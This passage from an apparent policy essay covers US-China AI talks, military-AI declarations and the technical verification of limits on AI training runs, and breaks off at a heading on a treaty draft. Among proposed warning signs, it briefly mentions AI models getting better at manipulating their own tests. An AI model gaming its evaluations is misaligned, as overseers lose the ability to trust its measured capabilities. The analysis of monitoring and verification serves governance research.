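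Donald Trump received Xi in Washington a few days later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the meeting closed, noted that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and would meet again by November. They would also establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

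The US and Chinese governments both announced an AI safety channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident, and it is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Without a definition, neither country can break the agreement, because a government that hid an accident could always say it was not serious enough to report. The channel may still be useful when both sides want to talk, for example after two drones collide. But either side may refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023, when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

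Both governments avoided promising anything more. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank on technology competition. Neither side agreed to slow development. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as insisting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This fits the position Trump took at the United Nations in 2018.

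### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The claim that they reached an understanding on military AI rests on what Bessent told the television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his words. He described the understanding in three ways:

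- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are very different rules. The first would cover a drone choosing one soldier as its target, so it would restrict weapons that armies are now developing. The third covers only the start of a large operation. Under it, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Almost no government would start a war without a human decision, so the third version would not change what the two armies do. Bessent also does not command any forces, and officers cannot tell from an interview with him which version to follow.

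The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own appeal, though it does use the word "agreed" for a plan to develop the wider relationship. The appeal covers all AI, civilian and military, but the article does not mention military decisions.

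That omission does not prove Bessent wrong. Official summaries of summits leave out a great deal, and Beijing may have accepted the idea in private without wanting to publicise a limit on its army. Or Xi may have made a general remark about human control that the American side took as a military commitment. The public evidence does not show which happened. The leaders were not close on AI in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

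Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Neither has published a way to check it. If a Chinese drone attacked without a human decision, the United States would probably not know, and if it did find out, it could not cite any agreed wording that China had violated. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, but that may be true mainly because the understanding restricts so little.

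### Declarations that any country can endorse

The United States tried a broader approach in February 2023 with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, but not China or Russia. Governments that endorse it say they will, among other things, review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A competent army would want to do most of this anyway. The first version also said humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States removed this before other governments endorsed the text in November 2023.

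The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments can endorse a text at the end of each summit.

- The Hague, 2023: About 60 countries endorsed a "call to action" that committed them to little beyond further discussion. The United States and China were both among them.
- Seoul, 2024: About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", which was more specific and mentioned human control over nuclear weapons. The United States accepted it and China did not.
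- A Coruña, Spain, February 2026: Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed. The United States and China did not.

None of these documents is binding, and none lets one country check whether another is complying. Even so, support fell as the texts became more concrete. The change of government in the United States explains its reversal at least as well as the wording does. But that cannot explain why China, which had the same leader at all three summits, accepted the vaguest text and refused the other two.

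Britain and South Korea signed the principles in February and resisted binding rules in November. These positions are consistent if both governments believe armies should use AI responsibly but do not want other countries to enforce that standard on them.

### Binding laws that exempt armies

Governments have accepted real legal duties on AI, but only for civilian uses.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it that month. The convention requires countries that join to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report on what they have done. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

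The defence exemption is weaker evidence of reluctance to limit military AI than it appears. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already excludes national defence from its work, so the negotiators did not have to consider and reject limits on armies to arrive at the exemption.

The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, is much stricter. Companies that use AI for a prohibited purpose can be fined up to 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, and officials can demand documents and tests. The EU can enforce the law because its courts and regulators have authority over the companies it governs. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

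The EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so a company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army must still follow the Act for the civilian product. Some of the testing it does will benefit the army too. A model that a company trains only for the army is exempt. Rules on civilian AI can therefore affect some of the technology that armies use, but they also give governments and contractors a reason to keep the most sensitive work separate from civilian products.

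According to the Act's preamble, international law is a more suitable framework for AI in warfare. That law would have to come from talks like those in Geneva, which Russia blocked the EU from attending.

### How strict the commitments are, and who accepts them

| Commitment | Legally binding | Covers armies | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Only sets a programme of talks | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
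| Nuclear decision statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| REAIM, 2023 | No | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| REAIM, 2024 | No | Yes | Accepted | Declined |
| REAIM, 2026 | No | Yes | Declined | Declined |
| Political declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Led it | Declined |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes | No | Signed | Outside it |

No commitment in the table is both legally binding and specifically about military use. Those that the United States and China both accepted are vague, require little of them, or only arrange more talks. The governments calling for the earliest treaty, such as Austria, Ireland and Panama, would give up much less by signing one than the United States, Russia or China would.

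Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern. If the two powers now honour everything they have accepted, that will be poor evidence that they would honour a limit on autonomous weapons or on training runs.

A government's refusal of these texts is also weak evidence that it opposes the limits themselves. Under each text, governments would promise restraint with no way to see whether a rival was doing the same. By the theory set out earlier, a cautious government should reject such a promise if the forbidden weapon is valuable, even if it would gladly accept the same limit with good monitoring. Russia's conduct in Geneva suggests that it does not want the limit on any terms. The record is less clear for the United States and China, because none of these texts offered them a limit they could verify.

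## Technical studies of whether AI rules can be checked

Whether the United States and China could have an AI limit that each can verify depends partly on engineering, and the answer is very different for weapons and data centres. Harack and colleagues were hopeful about data centres, assuming five years of serious effort, but they expected the same effort to raise the prospects for rules on AI weapons only from "very limited" to "limited".

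### Why human control of a weapon is hard to verify

Suppose a treaty requires a human operator to approve every attack by an armed drone. A drone that waits for approval and one that attacks on its own can have identical hardware and differ only in a software setting, which the army could change across its whole fleet the night after an inspection. Suspicion usually begins only after an attack, and even an observer who watches the strike cannot see whether a person approved it.

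*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts checking AI rules with nuclear inspection. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can measure what an AI system will do, and researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A rule requiring human approval avoids part of this problem, because an inspector only needs to know whether a person made the decision.

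In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who support a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed that armies record every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the record secret and give an international body only a hash, a short code calculated from the record. Any change to the record produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. If someone later disputed the attack, the army would have to produce the record, and the body would check it against the hash.

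This would stop an army from inventing evidence afterwards and would expose sensors and tactics only in disputed cases. But an army could leave an unlawful attack out of its records, and investigators would then have to learn about it some other way. A record also cannot show whether the operator really judged the target or just approved the computer's suggestion.

Another proposal relies on reviewing weapons before use. Members of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the United States, which is not a member, carries out similar reviews. Each government reviews its own weapons and does not have to show anyone the results. Reviews can prevent honest mistakes, but they give a rival little assurance. Publishing the test results would help somewhat, but they could be out of date after the next software update.

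*AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes inspecting a weapon's hardware to see whether it contains AI chips and which parts those chips control. If no circuit connects the chips to the trigger, new software alone should not be able to make the weapon fire by itself. To keep checking after the visit, inspectors could compare a hash of the weapon's software with that of the approved version, or leave behind a sensor that picks up the faint radio signals its electronics give off.

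All of this requires letting a rival examine the inside of a weapon. A military might accept that for a few large systems, such as uncrewed warships, but inspectors could not keep up with cheap drones that are bought and lost by the thousand.

### Finding the chips

A large training run leaves much more for inspectors to find. To check a limit on such runs, they would need to know where the chips are, including any a government has hidden, and what the known chips are doing. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if nobody can find undeclared ones.

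| Method | What it can detect | Access it needs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | New chips that never reach a declared site | Sales records and visits to factories | Who buys chips, and a country's total capacity |
| Satellites | Large undeclared data centres | None | Only what is visible from above |
| Power records | Heavy, steady use of electricity | Cooperation from power companies | Demand at other sites, including military ones |
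| Data-centre inspection | Missing or extra chips | Entry to the building | Layout, equipment and weak points in security |
| Records of chip use | Chip time that declared work does not explain | Logs or meters inside the building | How busy a cluster is, and when |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of declared work | Models, data and code, in a secured room | Potentially the most valuable secrets, if the room leaks |
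| Reports by insiders | Hidden sites, false records, secret runs | People who can speak safely | Whatever the insider knows |

An inventory of new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms make the special memory these chips need, and one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre.

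Chips already in use are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large buildings.

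Satellites can help find data centres. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (introduced in 2022) draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of that size. One experimental program that searches satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that level. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

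Electricity records become less useful in much the same way. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Worldwide, roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites with 10,000 chips if nobody tries to hide them. If a government does try to hide them, they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The lower figure rests on one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

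Inspectors could check declared sites with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start doing this immediately. But a count does not show what the chips are computing, which can change within hours.

### How quickly inspectors would have to act

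Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 operations, the lowest in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about what an H100 achieves in practice. A thousand chips together do 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the ceiling after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Ten thousand chips take about three days. The table gives the times for this ceiling and two higher ones, assuming that larger clusters lose no efficiency.

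| Chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Inspectors who came once a month, as nuclear inspectors do for the most sensitive material, could miss the three-day run. The 108-hour delay that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows is longer than the run. Even with 24 hours' notice, inspectors would arrive before the run ended only if someone raised the alarm within the first two days.

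Visits would therefore have to be backed by continuous monitoring. An alarm during the run could give other governments a chance to stop it, though three days leaves very little time to decide how to respond. A record that nobody can erase would reveal the run only afterwards, but it might still deter a government that fears the consequences. A higher ceiling would allow more time to respond but would also permit much more capable models.

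### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors could detect a secret run by accounting for the time of every chip. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours, however many chips share the work. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use nearly 10 percent of them. If the operator can prove that permitted work used 95 percent, the remaining 5 percent is too little for the run. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same run would use only 1 percent, and errors in the accounts could easily hide it. A low limit on the size of runs is therefore hardest to check in the biggest data centres, even though they are the easiest to find.

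Power meters can show whether the chips worked harder than the declared tasks required. To check whether the operator described those tasks truthfully, inspectors would have to repeat some of them. The most detailed recent plan for this is by Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. It works roughly as follows:

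1. A simple device copies all the data that passes between a group of chips and the outside world.
2. The device calculates hashes of the data and sends only the hashes to both governments. The data stays in the building.
3. The owner stores the data and describes what work each part came from.
4. The rival government picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed room in the data centre.
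5. Computers chosen by each government and by a third party repeat the work. If they agree, the room releases a short verdict.

A missing record, a result that does not match, or a disagreement between the computers would start an investigation. Each government needs to trust only its own computer, and the owner sees a copy of everything that leaves the room.

Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of records to find a false one. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a tenth of the records are false, 29 checks give a 95 percent chance. For the same chance, inspectors need about 300 checks if one record in a hundred is false, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is. These numbers hardly depend on the total number of records. The calculation assumes that a check always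 recognises a false record, and it covers only work that the device recorded.

Repeating an AI calculation exactly is hard because AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. A cheat could therefore blame a suspicious result on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which Cankaya also worked on, proposes recording the details that determine the order. Cankaya has used such details in a proof-of-concept program to reproduce the output of a small language model exactly.

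This system is also better at monitoring the use of trained models than at monitoring training. When a model answers questions, the devices can monitor groups of a few hundred chips separately. During training, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so the devices would have to surround the whole cluster or sample much faster connections. A simpler idea from Scher and Thiergart may be more useful for limiting training. Without examining any code, inspectors could check the cables to make sure that each group of, say, 128 chips has only a slow connection to the others. Such a connection is fast enough for answering questions but too slow for the groups to train a large model together.

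Insiders could expose almost any violation, including a data centre that no satellite has found. They would need a safe way to report and protection from their own government, perhaps including asylum. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, recommends that national leaders describe reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. This would apply Harari's idea of patriotism to individual engineers. But the method depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are, and a government that punishes leaks harshly will probably have fewer informants. This partly supports Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that a treaty would bind the more open country more tightly.

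### How ready the methods are

The four main studies make different assumptions, which explains part of their disagreement.

| Study | Main assumptions | Estimate of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Training works well across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover secret military uses | States could check rules on data centres after a few years of serious work |
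| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Violations use thousands of chips for several months, and states try hard to hide them | Methods that rely on people could start soon, but states could get around the devices until research advances |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Governments strongly want an agreement, and the likely cheats are well-funded states | Most methods need years of research, but inspections can often take their place |
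| Cankaya, 2026 | Each government works secretly with its companies, and guards or sensors protect every site | The aim is to install the system within weeks or months, but it is still a design |

Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They describe six largely separate layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices on the network, sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses.

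Their optimism about large violations depends on the scale they assume. Five thousand chips running for three months would do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times the lowest proposed ceiling of 10^24. Their optimism therefore does not extend to a ceiling that low.

The studies also disagree about security features in the chips. Harack and colleagues see promise in "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data and learn only the result. Some leading AI chips already offer it, so governments could introduce it quickly. Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break the current versions. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions and related security features. A hardware flaw might mean replacing millions of chips, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance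 of AI Compute* (2026) still rates secure areas inside AI chips as needing research before governments can rely on them to check compliance.

The sceptics seem to have the better case where a hostile state owns the chips. Harack and colleagues partly allow for this with a second approach that puts monitoring devices on the network. Their checks would take place in a neutral data centre that the rivals build and guard together. Cankaya goes further and recommends that researchers put much less effort into developing advanced chips that both rivals can trust. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

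Engineers have built and tested many of the parts needed to check AI rules. Stock exchanges and armies already use devices that copy network traffic, and the British government's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing with the AI company Anthropic. Researchers have built an AI inspector that uses readings such as power use and temperature to classify chips as training a model or running one.

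Other parts exist only as designs or are too slow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would monitor the traffic of a whole data centre, but gives only an outline of the design. Some mathematical proofs can show that a model produced an answer without revealing the model, which would remove the need for a sealed room. In one test, the proof for a single pass through a medium-sized model took 803 seconds, while the chip could normally do the calculation itself in less than one second.

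None of the four studies reports a test of a complete system against a team with a state's resources. Such a test would also show how often honest operators set off alarms. Cankaya notes that a mismatch does not show whether it came from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit, so rivals could not treat every mismatch as a breach.

Cankaya's system also does not cover hidden data centres. When a reader objected to this in the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya agreed that it was a very important problem and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

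The studies are less independent than they look. Scher, of MIRI, and Miles Brundage, who worked on the six-layer study, both co-wrote the Oxford report. Several of the same people advised the UN board, which nevertheless found no consensus on hardware that rival states could use to check each other. The most optimistic experts expected production to begin after two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic considered it totally impossible.

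An earlier study, published by Baker in 2023, gives the optimists some historical support. It compared the main obstacles to checking AI training with those that nuclear inspectors had faced. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be conceivable. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting chips would cost no more than nuclear inspections do, and concluded that with enough preparation the difficulties would resemble those states had already managed.

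That comparison relied mainly on security features in the chips. Two years later, the study led by Baker found severe unsolved problems with these features, so the preparation now looks harder than it did in 2023. The comparison is more convincing on cost and the disclosure of locations.

### When better monitoring means better spying

Even if engineers solve most of these problems, governments might still refuse to use the result. Daley explains why with a reference agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers, and could carry out the run only under monitoring. This is less restrictive than a ceiling, because each country can keep developing AI as long as it warns the other.

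National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical office would receive limited reports and compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, the office could ask for access. The governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

Daley argues that progress in AI can worsen the transparency-security trade-off. Software that can spot a forbidden run in a mass of data can also extract other secrets from it. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns in chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing would be in an emergency. A government must also consider what a rival might use future AI to learn from data collected today.

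A government that fears such discoveries shares less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Officials and politicians who dislike the agreement can then cite this uncertainty to demand closer inspection, as opponents of a full nuclear test ban did. Closer inspection revives the fear of spying, and the cycle repeats. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

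His main remedy is to design the monitoring so that the inspected country can check what is collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole system facing a hostile state. He also wants trusted experts to test supposed weaknesses under conditions agreed in advance, so that opponents cannot easily start a new technical dispute whenever a deal comes close. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

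Cankaya's sealed room has a similar aim. If it worked perfectly, inspection would reveal only whether a state was complying, as in Coe and Vaynman's most hopeful case. In practice, inspectors could probably still tell roughly how busy a cluster was from the flow of hashes.

Much of the spying that Daley describes would also happen without a treaty. The United States and China can already use AI to study satellite images of each other, as well as each other's job advertisements, scientific papers and chip purchases, and refusing inspection would not stop them. A government should therefore ask how much more its rival would learn from inspection. A weekly report that no run had passed the limit would add little, but detailed records from a military data centre could add a great deal.

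Better technology can also make an agreement easier to reach, as the sensor at the missile plant did in 1987. Daley shows how his cycle could work, but he gives no example of a negotiation that failed because monitoring had improved. His argument is still a good reason to consider how much sensitive information a new monitoring device would leak, as well as how well it detects violations.

### Why compute becomes a weaker measure

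All these methods measure computation, but governments care about what a model can do. If better algorithms halved every nine months the computation needed for a given capability, as they once did in image recognition, a capability that requires 10^24 operations today would require only 10^23 after about two and a half years.

A hundred chips could then train that model in 29 days, inside a container that looks ordinary in satellite images. To keep preventing such models, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it applied to sites that nobody can find. Faster chips would make this happen sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks, because there would still be few chip factories and inspectors could still monitor each chip they knew about.

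A ceiling on training computation can also miss abilities that a model gains afterward. "Reasoning" models work through a question at length before answering, and they often do better with more computing time. Daley notes that this can give a model new abilities without another training run. Two countries could train identical models under the same ceiling, and the one with more chips could still get much better results. Developers also improve finished models with further training that may need comparatively little computation.

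Governments could extend the rules to the use of trained models. Large-scale use also needs many chips, so Harack and colleagues expect hardware controls to remain useful however AI develops. But inspectors would then examine the work of ordinary customers, companies and armies, and some rules would require them to judge its purpose. That would expose far more secrets than checking the size of a training run.

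Baker and colleagues doubt that states can indefinitely prevent AI from gaining any particular ability. They think verification could instead give governments time to study the most advanced models and prepare defences before many others can build similar ones. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms. Limits on experiments would be especially hard to check, because an algorithm takes up almost no space and researchers can test many ideas on a few chips.

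## Draft agreements on AI and how each would answer a breach

A government that detects a forbidden training run still has to decide how to respond. Proposals for AI agreements include responses ranging from a complaint to the bombing of a data centre. In general, the more a proposal would require countries to give up, the harsher the response it includes.

### Agreeing when to brake

Some proposals ask for no promises, so no country can breach them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two countries' talks to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices that excludes export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly thinks that each country getting better at building AI safely matters much more than both doing the same things. Each country would keep its full freedom to develop AI, but so would its rival,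 and restraining the rival was a patriot's reason to accept shared rules.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China need to agree only on which catastrophes they both want to avoid (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026). They would settle a list of warning signs in advance, and each would slow or pause certain kinds of development when the signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating their own tests, and unusual growth in the use of chips. Until the signs appeared, each country could develop whatever it liked.

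Countries can more easily promise to slow down later than promise to slow down now. But many of these warning signs can be seen only inside a laboratory, and the country that is ahead has a reason to interpret them in its own favor. One of them may already have appeared. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If that counts as a warning sign, both countries would have to slow down on the day they signed, unless the drafters set the threshold above the present rate of progress.

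Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and punished heavily enough, that complying is rational. The Financial Action Task Force, where she chaired a group on risk, shows one way to penalize countries without a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks then treat business from those countries with suspicion. This has pushed many smaller countries to change their laws. But the task force has never listed the United States or China, and a similar body for AI would probably not dare to either.

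### Calls by AI companies and their staff to slow down

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 people had signed it by mid-September. The letter asks for tools rather than a limit, so it would give countries nothing to breach.

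Amodei proposes three steps in his September essay. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the last step would produce an agreement between rivals, and he promises to attempt it only "to the extent this is possible".

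Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for national legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one of the principles as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. American courts could enforce such a law, but Congress could repeal it, and it would not restrain a Chinese company working in China.

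In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The agreement would be between companies and would not by itself bind any state.

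They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could formally comply with the limit while its models became much more dangerous, and even inspectors with full access would find no breach.

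A country that slows down alone takes a risk, though perhaps a smaller one than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The economist Li Gan models this risk in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In his main example, a rival that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops completely. At first, about four-fifths of the rival's progress comes from the leader's methods, but it has less to copy as the gap closes. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of China's progress. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a leader can keep its lead through a short pause but not a long one.

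Amodei hopes pacing will gain an extra year or two without sacrificing the American lead. This reassures Americans but appeals much less to Beijing. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reports that Chinese experts see both sides of the American debate, those who want to slow down and those who want to race, as trying to contain China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

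### Trade limits as pressure and penalty

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China if it wants a deal that restrains both countries.

The obvious way to slow China's AI industry is to restrict its supply of chips and chipmaking machines. Before a deal, the United States could offer to relax these restrictions in return for Chinese restraint. After a deal, it could tighten them again if China cheated, without approval from a court or the Security Council. Each country would keep control of its own laboratories, and either could leave the deal by resuming the race and accepting the loss of trade.

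But the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has less trade to cut off if China breaks the deal. To make the threat stronger, it would first have to sell China more chips, which would strengthen a rival and which China would keep after a breach.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. This could work if Beijing believed that Washington would lift the controls in return for concessions. Otherwise, it would have no reason to make any.

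Washington might also decide not to carry out the threat. In 2025 the two countries rapidly escalated restrictions on each other, then negotiated to roll them back. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration then held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. A secret training run might well alarm officials more than espionage, but they would still have the truce to protect. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, expects American controls to follow a middle path between deal-making and strict enforcement. Beijing would then be unsure which breaches Washington would punish.

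The threat could also provoke the race it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to build superintelligence before the United States, but might feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

### An inspectorate that needs no accuser

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has to accuse another before inspectors can make a challenge visit, and no state has ever done so. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari want an AI treaty to avoid the need for an accusation. Their proposal came out of Uppsala University's April 2026 research sprint.

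They propose a new organisation with three ways of checking compliance:

- A worldwide network would continuously monitor power use, chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud computing, and data that operators volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the network found an anomaly or a member asked.
- Certain anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically.

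The proposal draws on 99 inspection and monitoring arrangements in 33 treaties. When a treaty has only two members, they inspect each other in 95 percent of the arrangements. When a treaty has many members, an institution supplies the inspectors in 47 percent of them. Institutions also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. These figures support an independent agency for a worldwide treaty, but they suggest that the United States and China would inspect each other under a two-party deal.

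Automatic triggers would spare governments the embarrassment of an accusation. But members would still have to agree on how large an anomaly must be, and a country with something to hide would argue for a high threshold. Much of the data would also come from governments and companies, which could falsify or withhold it. Staffing would also be difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

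Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open what the treaty would limit, how a member could leave and what would happen after inspectors found a breach. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also focus on checking compliance, and argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. An audit can establish that a company broke a rule, but if the company's government approved of the breach, other states would need a way to respond.

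### The treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It*

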